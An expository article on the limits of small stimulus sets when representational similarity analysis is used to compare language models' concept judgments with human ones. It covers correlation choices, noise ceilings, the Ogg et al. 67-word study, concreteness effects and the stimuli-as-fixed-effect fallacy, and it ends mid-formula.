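# Limits of small stimulus sets in testing what language models know

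## How representational tests of knowledge work

A representational test of knowledge measures how a person or machine arranges a set of concepts relative to one another. The tester presents items two or three at a time, asks how alike they are, and compares the pattern of answers with those of other people or machines. Psychologists have used such tests on people since the mid-twentieth century. Neuroscientists later adapted them to brain recordings, and in recent years researchers have used them on large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Each item is called a stimulus and can be a word, picture, sentence or clip. Together the items make up the stimulus set. Most sets are small, with a few dozen to a few thousand common words or pictures of objects that suit human participants. What such a set can establish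 about a model depends first on how the method scores the answers.

### Relations instead of right answers

Most tests of language models score the share of answers that match an answer key. A model can correctly state that cows give milk and that hammers drive nails without showing whether it treats a cow as closer to a goat than to a hammer. Representational tests examine knowledge as the structure of such relations among concepts, so far as a system's judgments reveal it. They have no answer key, and instead measure how closely the model's judgments agree with people's.

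One reason to measure a model's representations is that a right answer can depend on things other than knowledge. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. Another reason is that accuracy and human-like structure are different enough that neither can be used to measure the other. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that more accurate image-recognition models often agree less well with human similarity judgments.

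Similarity testing can miss factual errors. A model could match people's similarity judgments for sixty animals and still output the claim that whales lay eggs. The test also penalizes a better-informed model where people are wrong. If most participants rate the whale as more similar to the shark than to the cow, a model that rates it as more similar to the cow scores lower. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) therefore present similarity testing as a complement to accuracy benchmarks.

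### From ratings to a table of distances

The simplest way to collect the judgments is pairwise rating. A participant sees two stimuli, such as the words "cow" and "goat", and rates how similar or related they are, often from 0 to 100. An alternative is triplet judgment, in which the participant picks the odd one out of three items or says which of two is closer to a third. Ogg and colleagues gave language models nearly the same pairwise task that human participants had done. An opening prompt explained the task, and each later prompt gave two words to rate from 0 to 100. The order of the pairs changed from one run to the next, and each run counted as one simulated participant. It matters whether the question uses "similar" or "related", because milk is closely related to cows but does not resemble them.

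The ratings then go into a dissimilarity matrix, a square table with the same stimuli down the side and across the top. Each cell holds the distance between two stimuli, which for a rating out of 100 is 100 minus the rating. The diagonal holds zeros, since the distance from a stimulus to itself is zero, and the upper half usually mirrors the lower, so a set of n stimuli yields n(n − 1)/2 separate distances. Stimulus sets stay small partly because this number grows so quickly: it is 6 for four words, 2,211 for the 67 common nouns in the study by Ogg and colleagues, and 499,500 for a thousand words.

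### Comparing two tables

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems using their dissimilarity matrices for the same stimuli. The researcher lists the distances from each matrix in the same order and correlates the two lists to get an alignment score. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value with its rank and so ignores how far apart the values are. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain that it is safer to expect only the order of the distances to agree, because nobody can be confident that distances in one system rise linearly with distances in the other. With ranks, a cautious person whose ratings all fall between 20 and 60 can agree perfectly with a model that uses the whole scale.

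The table gives invented similarity ratings for four words, which is enough to show the calculation. Using distances instead would reverse all the ranks but leave the correlation unchanged.

| Pair | People | Model | People's rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow–goat | 90 | 85 | 6 | 6 |
| phone–hammer | 40 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| cow–hammer | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| goat–hammer | 10 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
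| cow–phone | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| goat–phone | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is now the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. People rate the cow slightly closer than the goat to both the hammer and the phone, but in the model the goat is closer to both. These two reversals shift four ranks by one place each, so Σd² is 4, and the correlation over all six pairs is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. Dropping cow–goat and phone–hammer leaves only the four pairs that cross the boundary between animals and objects. The same reversals still give a Σd² of 4, but n falls to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/60, or 0.60.

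The two scores come from the same people and the same model, and differ only in the choice of items. The two pairs within a category are easy, in the sense that any system able to tell animals from objects will rank them on top, so including them raises the score. A cruder system, which rates every pair within a category 1 and every pair across the boundary 0, shows how much. It does not distinguish a cow's similarity to a hammer from a goat's, but its Spearman correlation with the people's ratings is 0.83 over the six pairs, close to the model's 0.89.

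Nili and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation where they knew which model had generated the data. Spearman's correlation ranked two category-based models above the true one. The researchers recommend Kendall's tau-a when some of the models being compared predict ties. This statistic takes every two entries in the list, counts how often both systems order them the same way, subtracts the number of reversals, and gives no credit for ties. On the six pairs above, the model scores 0.73 by tau-a and the crude system 0.53, a much wider gap.

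A score also needs a test against chance. The ordinary significance test for a correlation is unsuitable because each stimulus contributes to several distances, so the distances are not independent. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the common alternative, which is to shuffle the stimulus labels on one matrix many times and count how often the shuffled versions correlate at least as strongly as the real one. Four words allow only 24 labellings. In the example, three of them, including the correct one, give a correlation of 0.89 or more, so a score that high would occur by chance one time in eight. Swapping the model's "cow" and "goat" gives a correlation of 1. The software that Nili and colleagues published requires at least 20 stimuli for this test.

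### The noise ceiling

People disagree with one another, and the same person may answer differently a week later. No model can agree perfectly with all of them, so a raw score of, say, 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing the highest possible score, called the noise ceiling.

Nili and colleagues estimate the noise ceiling as a range, using a separate matrix for each participant. For the upper bound, they correlate each participant's matrix with the average of all the matrices and take the mean of these correlations. This estimate is too high because the average includes the participant's own ratings. For the lower bound, they correlate each participant's matrix with the average of everyone else's, which gives too low an estimate because the data are limited. The ceiling should lie between the two. If the best available model falls below the ceiling, a better model is worth looking for.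 If the model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1, the experiment needs more data or more careful measurement before it can reveal any remaining errors in the model.

In the four-word example, the disputed differences are one and two points on a scale of 100. Few people would be confident about whether a cow or a goat is more like a phone. Suppose the model's average correlation with individual participants over the four cross-boundary pairs were 0.60. If the participants correlated with one another no better than that, the model would have done as well as any model could. If they correlated at 0.95, the model would have missed a distinction that people share. The choice of items therefore affects both the model's score and the highest score any model could reach, and comparing two stimulus sets requires both numbers for each set.

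The ceiling must also match the kind of score. Group-level alignment is agreement with the average of many people's judgments, and individual-level alignment is agreement with one person's. Group-level scores tend to be higher because averaging cancels personal quirks and slips, and a ceiling for one kind of score is of little use for interpreting the other.

### Answers and activations

Researchers can build a dissimilarity matrix from a language model's activations as well as from ratings. Activations are the numerical values that the units of the model's network take on when it processes a word. A list of these values, called an embedding, can be treated as the word's position in a space where nearness represents similarity. Common measures of the distance between two embeddings are one minus the cosine of the angle between them, the straight-line distance, and one minus their correlation.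 The last, as Kriegeskorte and Kievit note, disregards the overall level of activity.

Comparing internal representations directly requires access to the network's interior, or at least to embeddings that its owner publishes, and the researcher must choose a layer and a distance measure. Collecting ratings requires only a system that answers questions. Ku and colleagues point out that outsiders can study only the behaviour of many leading models, because companies keep the weights, the numbers that training has set inside the network, private. Ogg and colleagues see a crucial advantage in ratings because they allow a comparison between any two systems that can give comparable answers, with no assumptions about what goes on inside.

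Distances based on activations and distances based on ratings support different claims. Human-like structure in the activations shows that the information is present somewhere in the network, but the model may or may not use it when answering. If the ratings have that structure, the model can use the relations to answer an explicit question, under one particular wording. Ratings are also subject to disturbances that don't affect activations. Models choose their words partly at random, and OpenAI's content filter blocked some harmless pairs in the experiments of Ogg and colleagues. The model also writes each rating as text, so the bias towards frequent numbers in the letter-counting experiment could plausibly affect ratings too, and ranking the answers would not remove it.

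### From Shepard to language models

Psychologists first used the method to study people, whose internal representations they could not inspect either. In the early 1960s the psychologist Roger Shepard developed multidimensional scaling, which takes a table of similarity judgments and looks for an arrangement of points, usually in a few dimensions, whose distances reproduce those judgments. The arrangement is a map of the stimuli as the participants judge them. In 1970 Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed second-order isomorphism, the idea that a mental representation need not resemble the thing it represents, but that the relations among representations should correspond to the relations among the things.

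*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) brought this approach to neuroscience to avoid having to match each unit of a computer model with a recording site in the brain, a pairing that is usually unknown. Two dissimilarity matrices for the same stimuli can be compared without that pairing, because their rows and columns are the stimuli. The paper demonstrated the technique by relating brain scans of people viewing objects to computational models of varying complexity. A companion study from the same year compared the visual cortex of monkeys and humans, using electrodes for the monkeys and scanners for the humans.

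Researchers have applied the same method to artificial networks. Sucholutsky and colleagues trace its use from image-recognition networks, which Joshua Peterson and others compared with human similarity judgments in 2018, to language models. With closed commercial models, researchers are again inferring a hidden structure from ratings alone, as they did when the method began.

### Tversky's objection

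Representing similarity as a table of distances assumes that similarity behaves like distance, and Tversky (1977) argued in *Features of Similarity* that human similarity judgments do not. A distance must satisfy three axioms. Minimality means that every object is at distance zero from itself and no closer to anything else, yet people recognise some stimuli as identical to themselves more reliably than others. Symmetry means that the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. The triangle inequality means that the distance between two objects cannot exceed the sum of their distances to a third. Tversky challenged this last axiom with an example adapted from William James, in which Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba resembles Russia because of their politics in the 1970s, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

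His main evidence concerned symmetry. He drew up 21 pairs of countries, each with one more prominent member, and had two groups of 77 students rate them on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries reversed between the groups. Ratings were reliably higher when the less prominent country came first, as in the similarity of North Korea to China, than when the prominent one did. Tversky explained this with a model in which similarity rises with the features that two objects share and falls with the features that only one of them has:

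S(a,b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A and B are the feature sets of the two objects, f measures how much a group of features counts, and θ, α and β are weights. People attend more to the object that comes first, so α exceeds β. Suppose the shared features count for 5, the features only North Korea has count for 1, and the features only China has count for 4, with θ = 1, α = 0.7 and β = 0.3. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 5 − 0.7 − 1.2 = 3.1, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 2.8 − 0.3 = 1.9.

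Tversky himself granted that symmetry seems to hold in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others, and his model predicts it whenever the question has no direction ("how similar are a and b to each other?"). Later experiments made the asymmetry look fragile. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, had 84 students rate pairs of animals and countries, including five pairs from Tversky's list, and found no reliable asymmetry. A larger experiment with 30 assorted pairs again failed to show the predicted effect in the ratings. The effect appeared only when each participant rated both orders of a pair in immediate succession, and it was small (4.22 against 3.97 on a nine-point scale). A shift of that size would barely change a correlation over widely spread distances, though it could reorder near-ties like the cross-boundary pairs in the four-word example.

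RSA is also less exposed to the objection than multidimensional scaling. Scaling has to fit the stimuli into a space, while RSA on ratings only correlates two lists and can do without the axioms. It leaves out the diagonal, where minimality applies. With Spearman's correlation, it uses only the order of the distances, and Tversky noted that the triangle inequality cannot be stated in terms of order. The analysis can include asymmetry if participants rate every pair in both directions, although researchers often skip this. In the data that Ogg and colleagues used, the models rated each pair in both orders, but each person rated it in only one. The defence is different for activations, where Kriegeskorte and Kievit hold that geometry is a useful description of how neurons jointly encode information, whether or not it succeeds as a theory of how people judge similarity.

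These replies leave a related difficulty unresolved. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) discusses Gregory Murphy and Medin's argument, drawn from Tversky's work, that two things have no single degree of similarity because the weight of a feature changes with the task and the surrounding stimuli. A cow and a goat may seem similar in a list of tools and phones, but much less similar in a list of farm animals.

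## What lists of object words and images show and leave out

If the surrounding items can change how similar a cow and a goat seem, the choice of list affects the answers a tester gets. It also determines which parts of a model's knowledge the test covers. A list of animals, vegetables and tools gives no evidence about how a model relates a debt to a promise, or limping to running.

### Coverage

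Coverage is how much of a claim's domain the stimulus set represents, so it depends on both the claim and the set. If the claim is only that a model ranks the relatedness of 67 object words much as people do, those words cover it completely. They cover only a small part of the claim that the model organizes common concrete nouns as people do, and almost none of the claim that it has human-like knowledge of the world.

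A large set can still have poor coverage. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* notes that ImageNet, a large photograph collection for training image-recognition systems, has many pictures of dogs but no category for people. Small sets are also laborious to widen, since adding one word to a set of 67 would give every participant 67 more pairs to rate. According to *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), early research relied on feature ratings and pairwise judgments, which scaled poorly and so were of limited use for capturing the vast range of human concepts.

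### Sixty-seven object words

The study by Ogg and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and later revised, used 67 words from a 2014 experiment by Thomas Carlson and others on when the meaning of a picture emerges in the brain's visual system. The words name 11 people or body parts (such as "chef", "fist" and "hair"), 16 animals, 21 natural objects and 19 man-made objects. Fifteen of the natural objects are fruits or vegetables. The list has no vehicles, clothes, musical instruments, fish, insects or abstract nouns.

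The eight people who finished all three sessions of Carlson's experiment provided the human ratings. Each judged all 2,211 pairs, using a slider to rate how semantically related the two objects were. For the language models, Ogg and colleagues created 24 simulated participants by combining eight surnames with three titles, addressing the model as "Ms. Olson" in one run and "Dr. Kim" in another, for example. Each simulated participant gave 4,489 ratings, one for every cell of the 67-by-67 table. The researchers then averaged the 24 tables from each model, averaged the eight human tables, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two averages.

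GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, agreed most closely with the human word ratings, scoring 0.740. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.736, and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.456. When the researchers dropped the names and titles and simply repeated the task, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.758, the highest in the study.

The researchers also scored pairs within a category, such as cow–goat, separately from pairs from different categories, such as cow–phone. The table gives both results for six of the systems. Gemma 2 is a small model that can run on a personal computer. GloVe, from 2014, is a fixed list of word embeddings calculated from how often words occur near each other. It cannot answer questions, so the researchers measured the distances between its embeddings.

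| System | All pairs | Within categories | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.740 | 0.781 | 0.598 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.736 | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.780 | 0.510 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.474 |
| GloVe | 0.643 | 0.801 | 0.485 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.456 | 0.472 | 0.293 |

All six systems agreed with people better on pairs within a category than on pairs from different categories. The models with the highest scores tended to rate cross-category pairs near zero, while people still distinguished among them. Ogg and colleagues conclude that human raters see some nuance in these relations that the models don't capture well. For example, a person might connect a carrot with a stove more than with a church, but a model that rates both pairs near zero can show little difference between them.

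The raters may have agreed less about the cross-category pairs, which could explain some of the gap. Separate noise ceilings for the two kinds of pair would show how much.

GloVe's result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a high score reflects sophisticated knowledge. Within categories, it scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, although it is a decade older and only a table of word statistics. Data on which words occur together in ordinary text seem to be enough to rank animals against animals and vegetables against vegetables. GPT-4o did better than GloVe on cross-category pairs and at distinguishing them from within-category pairs.

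### How far categories alone can go

The overall score reflects both fine distinctions and the coarse division into people, animals, natural objects and man-made objects. The coarse division alone could produce a high score. Of the 2,211 word pairs, 556 (about 25%) join two words from the same category. The crude system from the four-word example rates these pairs 1 and all others 0. Its highest possible Spearman correlation with a long list of untied human ratings is √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of pairs rated 1. With p at 0.25, the maximum is 0.75, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.740.

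The crude system would reach 0.75 only if people rated every within-category pair above every cross-category pair. They almost certainly do not, since a carrot is arguably more related to a stove than to a waterfall, which the list also classes as a natural object. The system's real score would therefore be lower. Even so, an overall score in the 0.7s on this list is weak evidence of fine-grained agreement. The separate scores for within-category and cross-category pairs are better evidence, because the crude system rates all pairs of the same kind equally and so cannot reproduce any of their order. GPT-4o's scores of 0.781 and 0.598 show that it reproduced much of the order in both groups.

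AlexNet, an image-recognition network far simpler than the GPT models, is a real system that comes close to the crude one. In the same study's picture experiments, one version of AlexNet scored 0.407 over all pairs on one set of pictures, but only 0.109 within categories and 0.051 between them, and neither of the lower scores was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Almost all of its agreement with people therefore came from telling the categories apart, which the overall score alone does not show.

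### The same objects as pictures

For the picture experiments, Ogg and colleagues used the 55 of the 67 objects that they could match in THINGS, a large database of object photographs. Each object appeared both as a cut-out on a grey background, from the same family of materials as the original words, and as a natural photograph with its surroundings. The models rated the similarity of each pair of pictures.

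The researchers also changed the human standard, replacing the eight raters' judgments with distances from a statistical model of the choices people had made when picking the odd one out of three THINGS pictures. The model predicts such choices about as well as the noise in them allows, but it is still a substitute for direct ratings. The image scores are therefore not strictly comparable with the 0.740 for words.

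The models matched this standard less closely than they had matched the human word ratings. The researchers then had each model write a description of every picture before rating the pairs from its own descriptions. The scores rose in every case.

| Model | Grey background, rated directly | Grey background, from descriptions | Natural photograph, rated directly | Natural photograph, from descriptions |
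|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.545 | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.653 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.533 | 0.592 | 0.537 | 0.665 |
| GPT-4-Vision | 0.518 | 0.635 | 0.529 | 0.613 |

The improvement suggests that the models' knowledge of the objects was not the main obstacle. A model that gives more human-like ratings after describing the pictures already had the relevant information, but made less use of it when comparing the pictures directly. GPT-4o's ratings of the words alone also suggest this, since they correlated with the picture-based human standard at 0.686, better than its ratings of the pictures did. A low score on an image set can therefore reflect how the model gets from picture to answer as much as any gap in its knowledge of the objects.

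Human ratings were more consistent across words and pictures than GPT-4o's. The eight raters' judgments of words correlated at 0.729 with the picture-based standard, even though that standard came from different people doing a different task. GPT-4o's word ratings correlated with its own picture ratings at only 0.478 for the grey-background set and 0.527 for the natural photographs. A tester who used only words or only pictures would have missed this inconsistency, one of the clearest differences between people and models in the study.

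The grey-background pictures come from a set of 92 images that the 2008 comparison of human and monkey brains made famous. *Overfitting the Literature to One Set of Stimuli and Data* (Grootswagers and Robinson, 2021) identifies more than 35 publications that reused the images or the accompanying brain recordings. Some images fit their labels badly. A picture of hair counts as animate because hair is part of the human body, and one "animal" is a cut-out wolf figurine. A more serious problem is that many of the animate pictures show faces, which look alike on average. A network can therefore separate animate from inanimate pictures partly by simple visual features, with no knowledge of what the objects are. Grootswagers and Robinson note that the sharp animate–inanimate divide in brain responses is less prominent in studies that control for such visual differences.

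OpenAI's content filter narrowed the picture set further. It rejected some photographs, mostly of hair and ears, so Ogg and colleagues chose images that would usually get past it. The filter also blocked "man" and "apple" in one version of the description task. The researchers considered these blocks mistakes. Such mistakes remove items for reasons unrelated to the question under study, and only for the model that has the filter.

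### Agreement among people and among runs

The eight human raters agreed only moderately, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.363 to 0.654 and a median of 0.504. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.740 is above that range, but this doesn't show that the model outdid the people, because the 0.740 compares an average of 24 runs with an average of eight people, while the human figures compare individuals.

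The figures allow a rough estimate of fairer benchmarks, assuming that each rater's answers combine relations shared by all eight with independent noise. With a typical correlation of 0.504 between two raters, standard formulas for averaged ratings give one person an expected correlation of about 0.66 with the average of the other seven. A perfect account of the shared relations would correlate at about 0.94 with the average of all eight. GPT-4o falls between these benchmarks: it predicted the group's average better than a typical member would, but missed a good deal of what the raters had in common. The assumption treats every personal difference as noise, although some may reflect real variation in what people know.

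The simulated participants varied far less than the people did. Ogg and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 as raters agree more closely on each pair. It was 0.49 for the human raters and much higher for runs of GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. No model combined human-like variety with strong agreement with the average human ratings. Some, including GPT-3.5 (0.58 to 0.71) and the small model Gemma (0.42), came closer to the human spread, but their average ratings matched the human average less well.

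Giving each run a surname did not make it behave like a different person. The best match between any single run and any single human was 0.633, for a run of GPT-4o-mini. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, changed how consistent the runs were but barely affected their average agreement with people. Using 24 runs helps average out a model's randomness but is a poor substitute for sampling 24 people.

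### The researchers' own limits

Ogg and colleagues write that their materials, like all stimulus sets, are limited in scope and may have biases. They attribute much of this to the fact that the sets come from human testing, where participants' time and patience limit the number of items. They suggest that a fuller test of what models know might extend the method to more sentences, paragraphs, audio clips or movies, and to stimuli that better target expertise, emotions or personality.

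They also point out that eight raters are few, and that using single words without context may have disadvantaged some systems. BERT, a 2018 language model that relies on surrounding text to interpret a word, scored a low 0.188, possibly in part because it was tested on isolated words.

The study used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models. There appears to be no published repetition of the experiment with models from 2026. The scores describe how particular older systems behaved and shouldn't be used to judge current ones. The findings about the word list, such as how much of a score categories alone can supply, don't depend on the age of the models.

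### Abstract words

Every word on the list names something a person could see, and all but a few name something a person could touch. Psychologists call this property concreteness and measure it by asking people to rate words on a scale from abstract to concrete, where "table" rates as far more concrete than "justice". A list of concrete nouns can't show how a model arranges abstract nouns, or whether it separates them from concrete ones as people do.

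The separation can account for a noticeable part of an alignment score. For *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) selected 40 German nouns that were related in meaning but varied in concreteness. Forty people picked the odd word out in triplets of these nouns, covering all 9,880 possible combinations. Nobody mentioned concreteness to them during this task. The researchers turned the choices into a dissimilarity matrix and compared it with the distances between word embeddings from five language systems. Word2vec had the highest correlation with the human matrix, at 0.53.

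Iaia and colleagues tested how much concreteness contributed by removing it from the embeddings. They used several hundred other words to estimate how an embedding changes, on average, as a word becomes more concrete. They then subtracted the part predicted by concreteness from the embeddings of the 40 test words and recalculated the correlations. The correlations fell by 20.6% on average and by 26% for word2vec, which would take word2vec's correlation from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, word length or spelling similarity instead changed the correlations by less than 7.6%.

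The paper's title attributes the alignment to a concreteness effect, and its abstract calls the contribution substantial. The results suggest a smaller contribution, because about four-fifths of the agreement remained after the researchers subtracted concreteness. The subtraction removes only the part of concreteness that has a straight-line relationship with the embedding, though, so some of its influence could remain. On the other hand, the researchers chose words that varied widely in concreteness and as little as possible in other properties, which favours a large effect. The five systems are also old and simple compared with current chat models, and for the two more advanced types, BERT and GPT-2, the researchers used only the input embeddings, before the network processes them.

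Concreteness poses much the same problem as the boundary between animals and objects. When a list mixes abstract and concrete words, a model can gain credit for telling the two kinds apart. Using only concrete words prevents this, but the test then provides no evidence about abstract meaning.

More recent models have not clearly closed the gap on abstract words. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested which kinds of experience 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tie to abstract concepts. The models generated responses instead of rating similarity, and the study compared how often people's and models' responses to each concept fell into each category of experience. All 21 models agreed with people far less than people agreed with one another, and larger or generally stronger models were not reliably closer. Because the task was different, these results can't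 be compared with GPT-4o's 0.740 to measure a drop from concrete to abstract words. They do show that human-like answers about objects are a poor reason to assume that a model treats abstractions as people do.

### What words feel like and what bodies do

A test can also have poor coverage because of the type of question used. People know how a flower smells and how to pick one, but general relatedness ratings do not test either kind of knowledge. A model could rate "hammer" and "pliers" as closely related because the words occur in similar texts, even if it has learned nothing about how people grip these tools.

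Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, examined this kind of knowledge with two large sets of norms, which are published average human ratings of words. The Glasgow norms cover 5,553 English words, and the researchers used seven of their scales, which rate how pleasant, exciting, controllable, large, masculine or feminine, concrete and easy to imagine a thing is. The Lancaster norms cover about 40,000 words and rate how strongly people experience each concept through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. The 4,442 words that appear in both sets include verbs and abstract nouns as well as object names. This range matters to Xu and colleagues because they consider tests of object words or colour words alone too narrow to capture the concepts of daily life.

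The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models nearly the same instructions as the human raters. The one change was to ask how human beings experience each word, because a model asked about bodily experience consistently replied that it had no body. The models were therefore predicting what people would say about sensation and movement.

The models agreed with people most on the Glasgow scales and less on the sensory and motor ones. For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the Glasgow scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, Saiz and colleagues (2025) also found that a range of models aligned significantly better with the Glasgow norms than with the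 six sensory scales of the Lancaster norms.

Xu and colleagues also built dissimilarity matrices, which record the distance between each pair of words. They treated a word's six sensory ratings as its position in a six-dimensional space, and did the same for the other two groups of scales. For the two OpenAI models, the correlation with individual people's matrices was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for the senses than for the Glasgow scales, but about 0.21 lower for actions. For the Google models, the correlations for the senses and for actions were both more than 0.2 lower than for the Glasgow scales.

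The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 accounted for all six successful comparisons on senses and actions. Its ratings of touch correlated at 0.76 with the human average, higher than its 0.64 for excitement, even though excitement is a Glasgow scale. It improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely connected with vision. Xu and colleagues link this to GPT-4's training on images as well as text, but acknowledge that the companies disclose too little to isolate the cause. All four models are now old, and the gap may be different in current ones. With any model, though, the same words can yield high or low agreement depending on what the tester asks about them.

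Xu and colleagues found no credible overall effect of concreteness on agreement. This need not contradict the German experiment, because the two studies measured different things. Xu and colleagues sorted the words by concreteness into groups of 100 and checked whether models predicted human ratings better in some groups than in others. Iaia and colleagues measured how much the contrast between abstract and concrete words adds to a similarity score. A model could rate both kinds of word equally well and still get part of its similarity score from distinguishing them.

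The pattern also depends on the words and the language. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026), 20 people and five models, up to GPT-4.1, rated 766 Mandarin verbs and nouns on ten dimensions. The words came from eight spoken stories. People and models diverged most on animacy, emotion and social content, whereas in the English data pleasantness was among the best-matched scales. The Mandarin study defined emotion differently and also used the ratings to predict brain activity in listeners, so it does not directly contradict the English one. Unlike tests that use only object words, both studies included verbs and asked about named dimensions, and both found weaknesses that a single relatedness score for 67 nouns would not have located.

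### The case for small sets

A short list of familiar objects has two advantages over a broader sample of words. First, researchers can control more closely for differences between the words. Words differ in length, frequency, concreteness and other properties, any of which could make people and models agree for uninteresting reasons. Because they needed only 40 nouns, Iaia and colleagues could match their abstract and concrete words for frequency, length and spelling, which made those explanations much less likely. Second, familiar words ensure that every participant understands every item, so differences in vocabulary aren't mistaken for differences in how people organize concepts.

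A small set also lets each participant judge every pair. Carlson's eight raters did this, which gave the researchers a full matrix for each person and let them compare individuals with each other and with single runs of a model. With a much larger set, each participant can judge only a fraction of the pairs, so researchers must estimate the remaining distances with a statistical model or combine many people's answers. The picture-based standard in the study by Ogg and colleagues is a statistical model of this kind, and it can't be used to compare individuals.

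Using the same stimulus set also makes results comparable. If each laboratory chose its own words, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or an easier list. Grootswagers and Robinson criticize the overuse of one set of 92 images, but they agree that comparing models' performance requires everyone to use the same data. They object that these images are badly suited to the purpose and should not be the only benchmark.

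Established object sets also come with human and brain data that would be expensive to collect again. Carlson's raters made their judgments a decade before GPT-4o existed, and those judgments were still usable because the words had not changed. For pictures, *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* provides brain responses to 8,740 images of its 720 objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Du and colleagues used 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments of 1,854 objects to derive a 66-dimensional space for people and for each of two models, GPT-3.5 and an early version of Gemini. The models' spaces aligned strongly with the human one and with activity in brain regions that respond selectively to categories such as faces and places. Most other kinds of stimulus have no comparable data, and without it researchers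 could not test whether a model's arrangement of concepts resembles the brain's in addition to matching people's stated judgments.

Small sets can also separate good models from poor ones. On the 67 words, GPT-4 scored 0.24 higher than GPT-3.5, and the small open model Llama 3 scored 0.586, compared with 0.245 for its predecessor, Llama 2. Changing the temperature shifted the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by about 0.01, and removing the simulated names shifted the GPT models' scores by between 0.01 and 0.07. The gaps between model generations are much larger than these shifts, so the list was long enough to detect them, but the 0.004 difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini is too small to rank one above the other.

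Failure on a small set is also more informative than success. One clear failure is enough to refute the claim that a model organizes concepts as people do, if the items fall within the claim's scope, but success supports the claim only if the items represent concepts in general. Llama 2's result of 0.245 on words such as "dog", "apple" and "chair" is strong evidence against any claim that it could rate the relatedness of everyday objects as people do, whatever the list leaves out. A small test on familiar objects is therefore a sensible first screen for new models.

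The screen's ranking still depends on which pairs the researcher counts. GPT-4o scored almost 0.1 higher than GloVe over all 2,211 pairs, but GloVe scored higher on the 556 pairs within categories.

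## Generalizing from the stimuli tested to those that were not

If counting different pairs of the same 67 words can reverse the order of two models, a different list of words might do so too. Few people test a model because they care about those particular words. They want to know how it organizes common concepts, most of which are on no list. The argument against drawing that conclusion straight from an alignment score has four premises:

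1. The score depends on the stimuli as well as on the model and the people.
2. The claim that researchers draw from it covers a whole domain, such as common concepts.
3. The researchers did not draw the stimuli at random from that domain.
4. Scores change when the stimuli change.

The score alone therefore does not support the claim. The claim may still be true, but supporting it requires something that connects the tested items to the untested ones, such as random sampling or a theory of why the items should behave alike.

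In the four-word example, dropping two pairs lowered the correlation from 0.89 to 0.60, so scores clearly depend on the stimuli. A defender of small sets can reply that much of this dependence is harmless. Some lists yield low scores only because people disagree about them, and dividing each score by its noise ceiling corrects for that. But it doesn't correct for easy pairs such as cow–goat, which raise the score without lowering the ceiling.

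### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists met the same problem in experiments on language. Suppose an experimenter times 40 people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs to find out whether people read nouns faster than verbs. A conventional significance test estimates whether the difference would recur if 40 new people read the same words. If the 20 nouns are unusually easy, the difference will recur with every new group, and testing more people will only make the experimenter more confident in it. The result holds for those 40 words but may not hold for nouns and verbs in general.

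Herbert H. Clark named the mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). In statistics, a factor is a fixed effect if the conclusion covers only the cases tested, and a random effect if those cases represent a larger population. The experimenter treated the words as fixed, then drew a conclusion that required them to be random. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a later explanation, credits Coleman with first raising the problem in 1964 and says it may apply equally to faces, voices, pictures and logic problems.

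Clark's remedy was to combine two tests. One, F1, treats the people as the sample, and the other, F2, treats the words as the sample. The combined statistic is

minF′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2)

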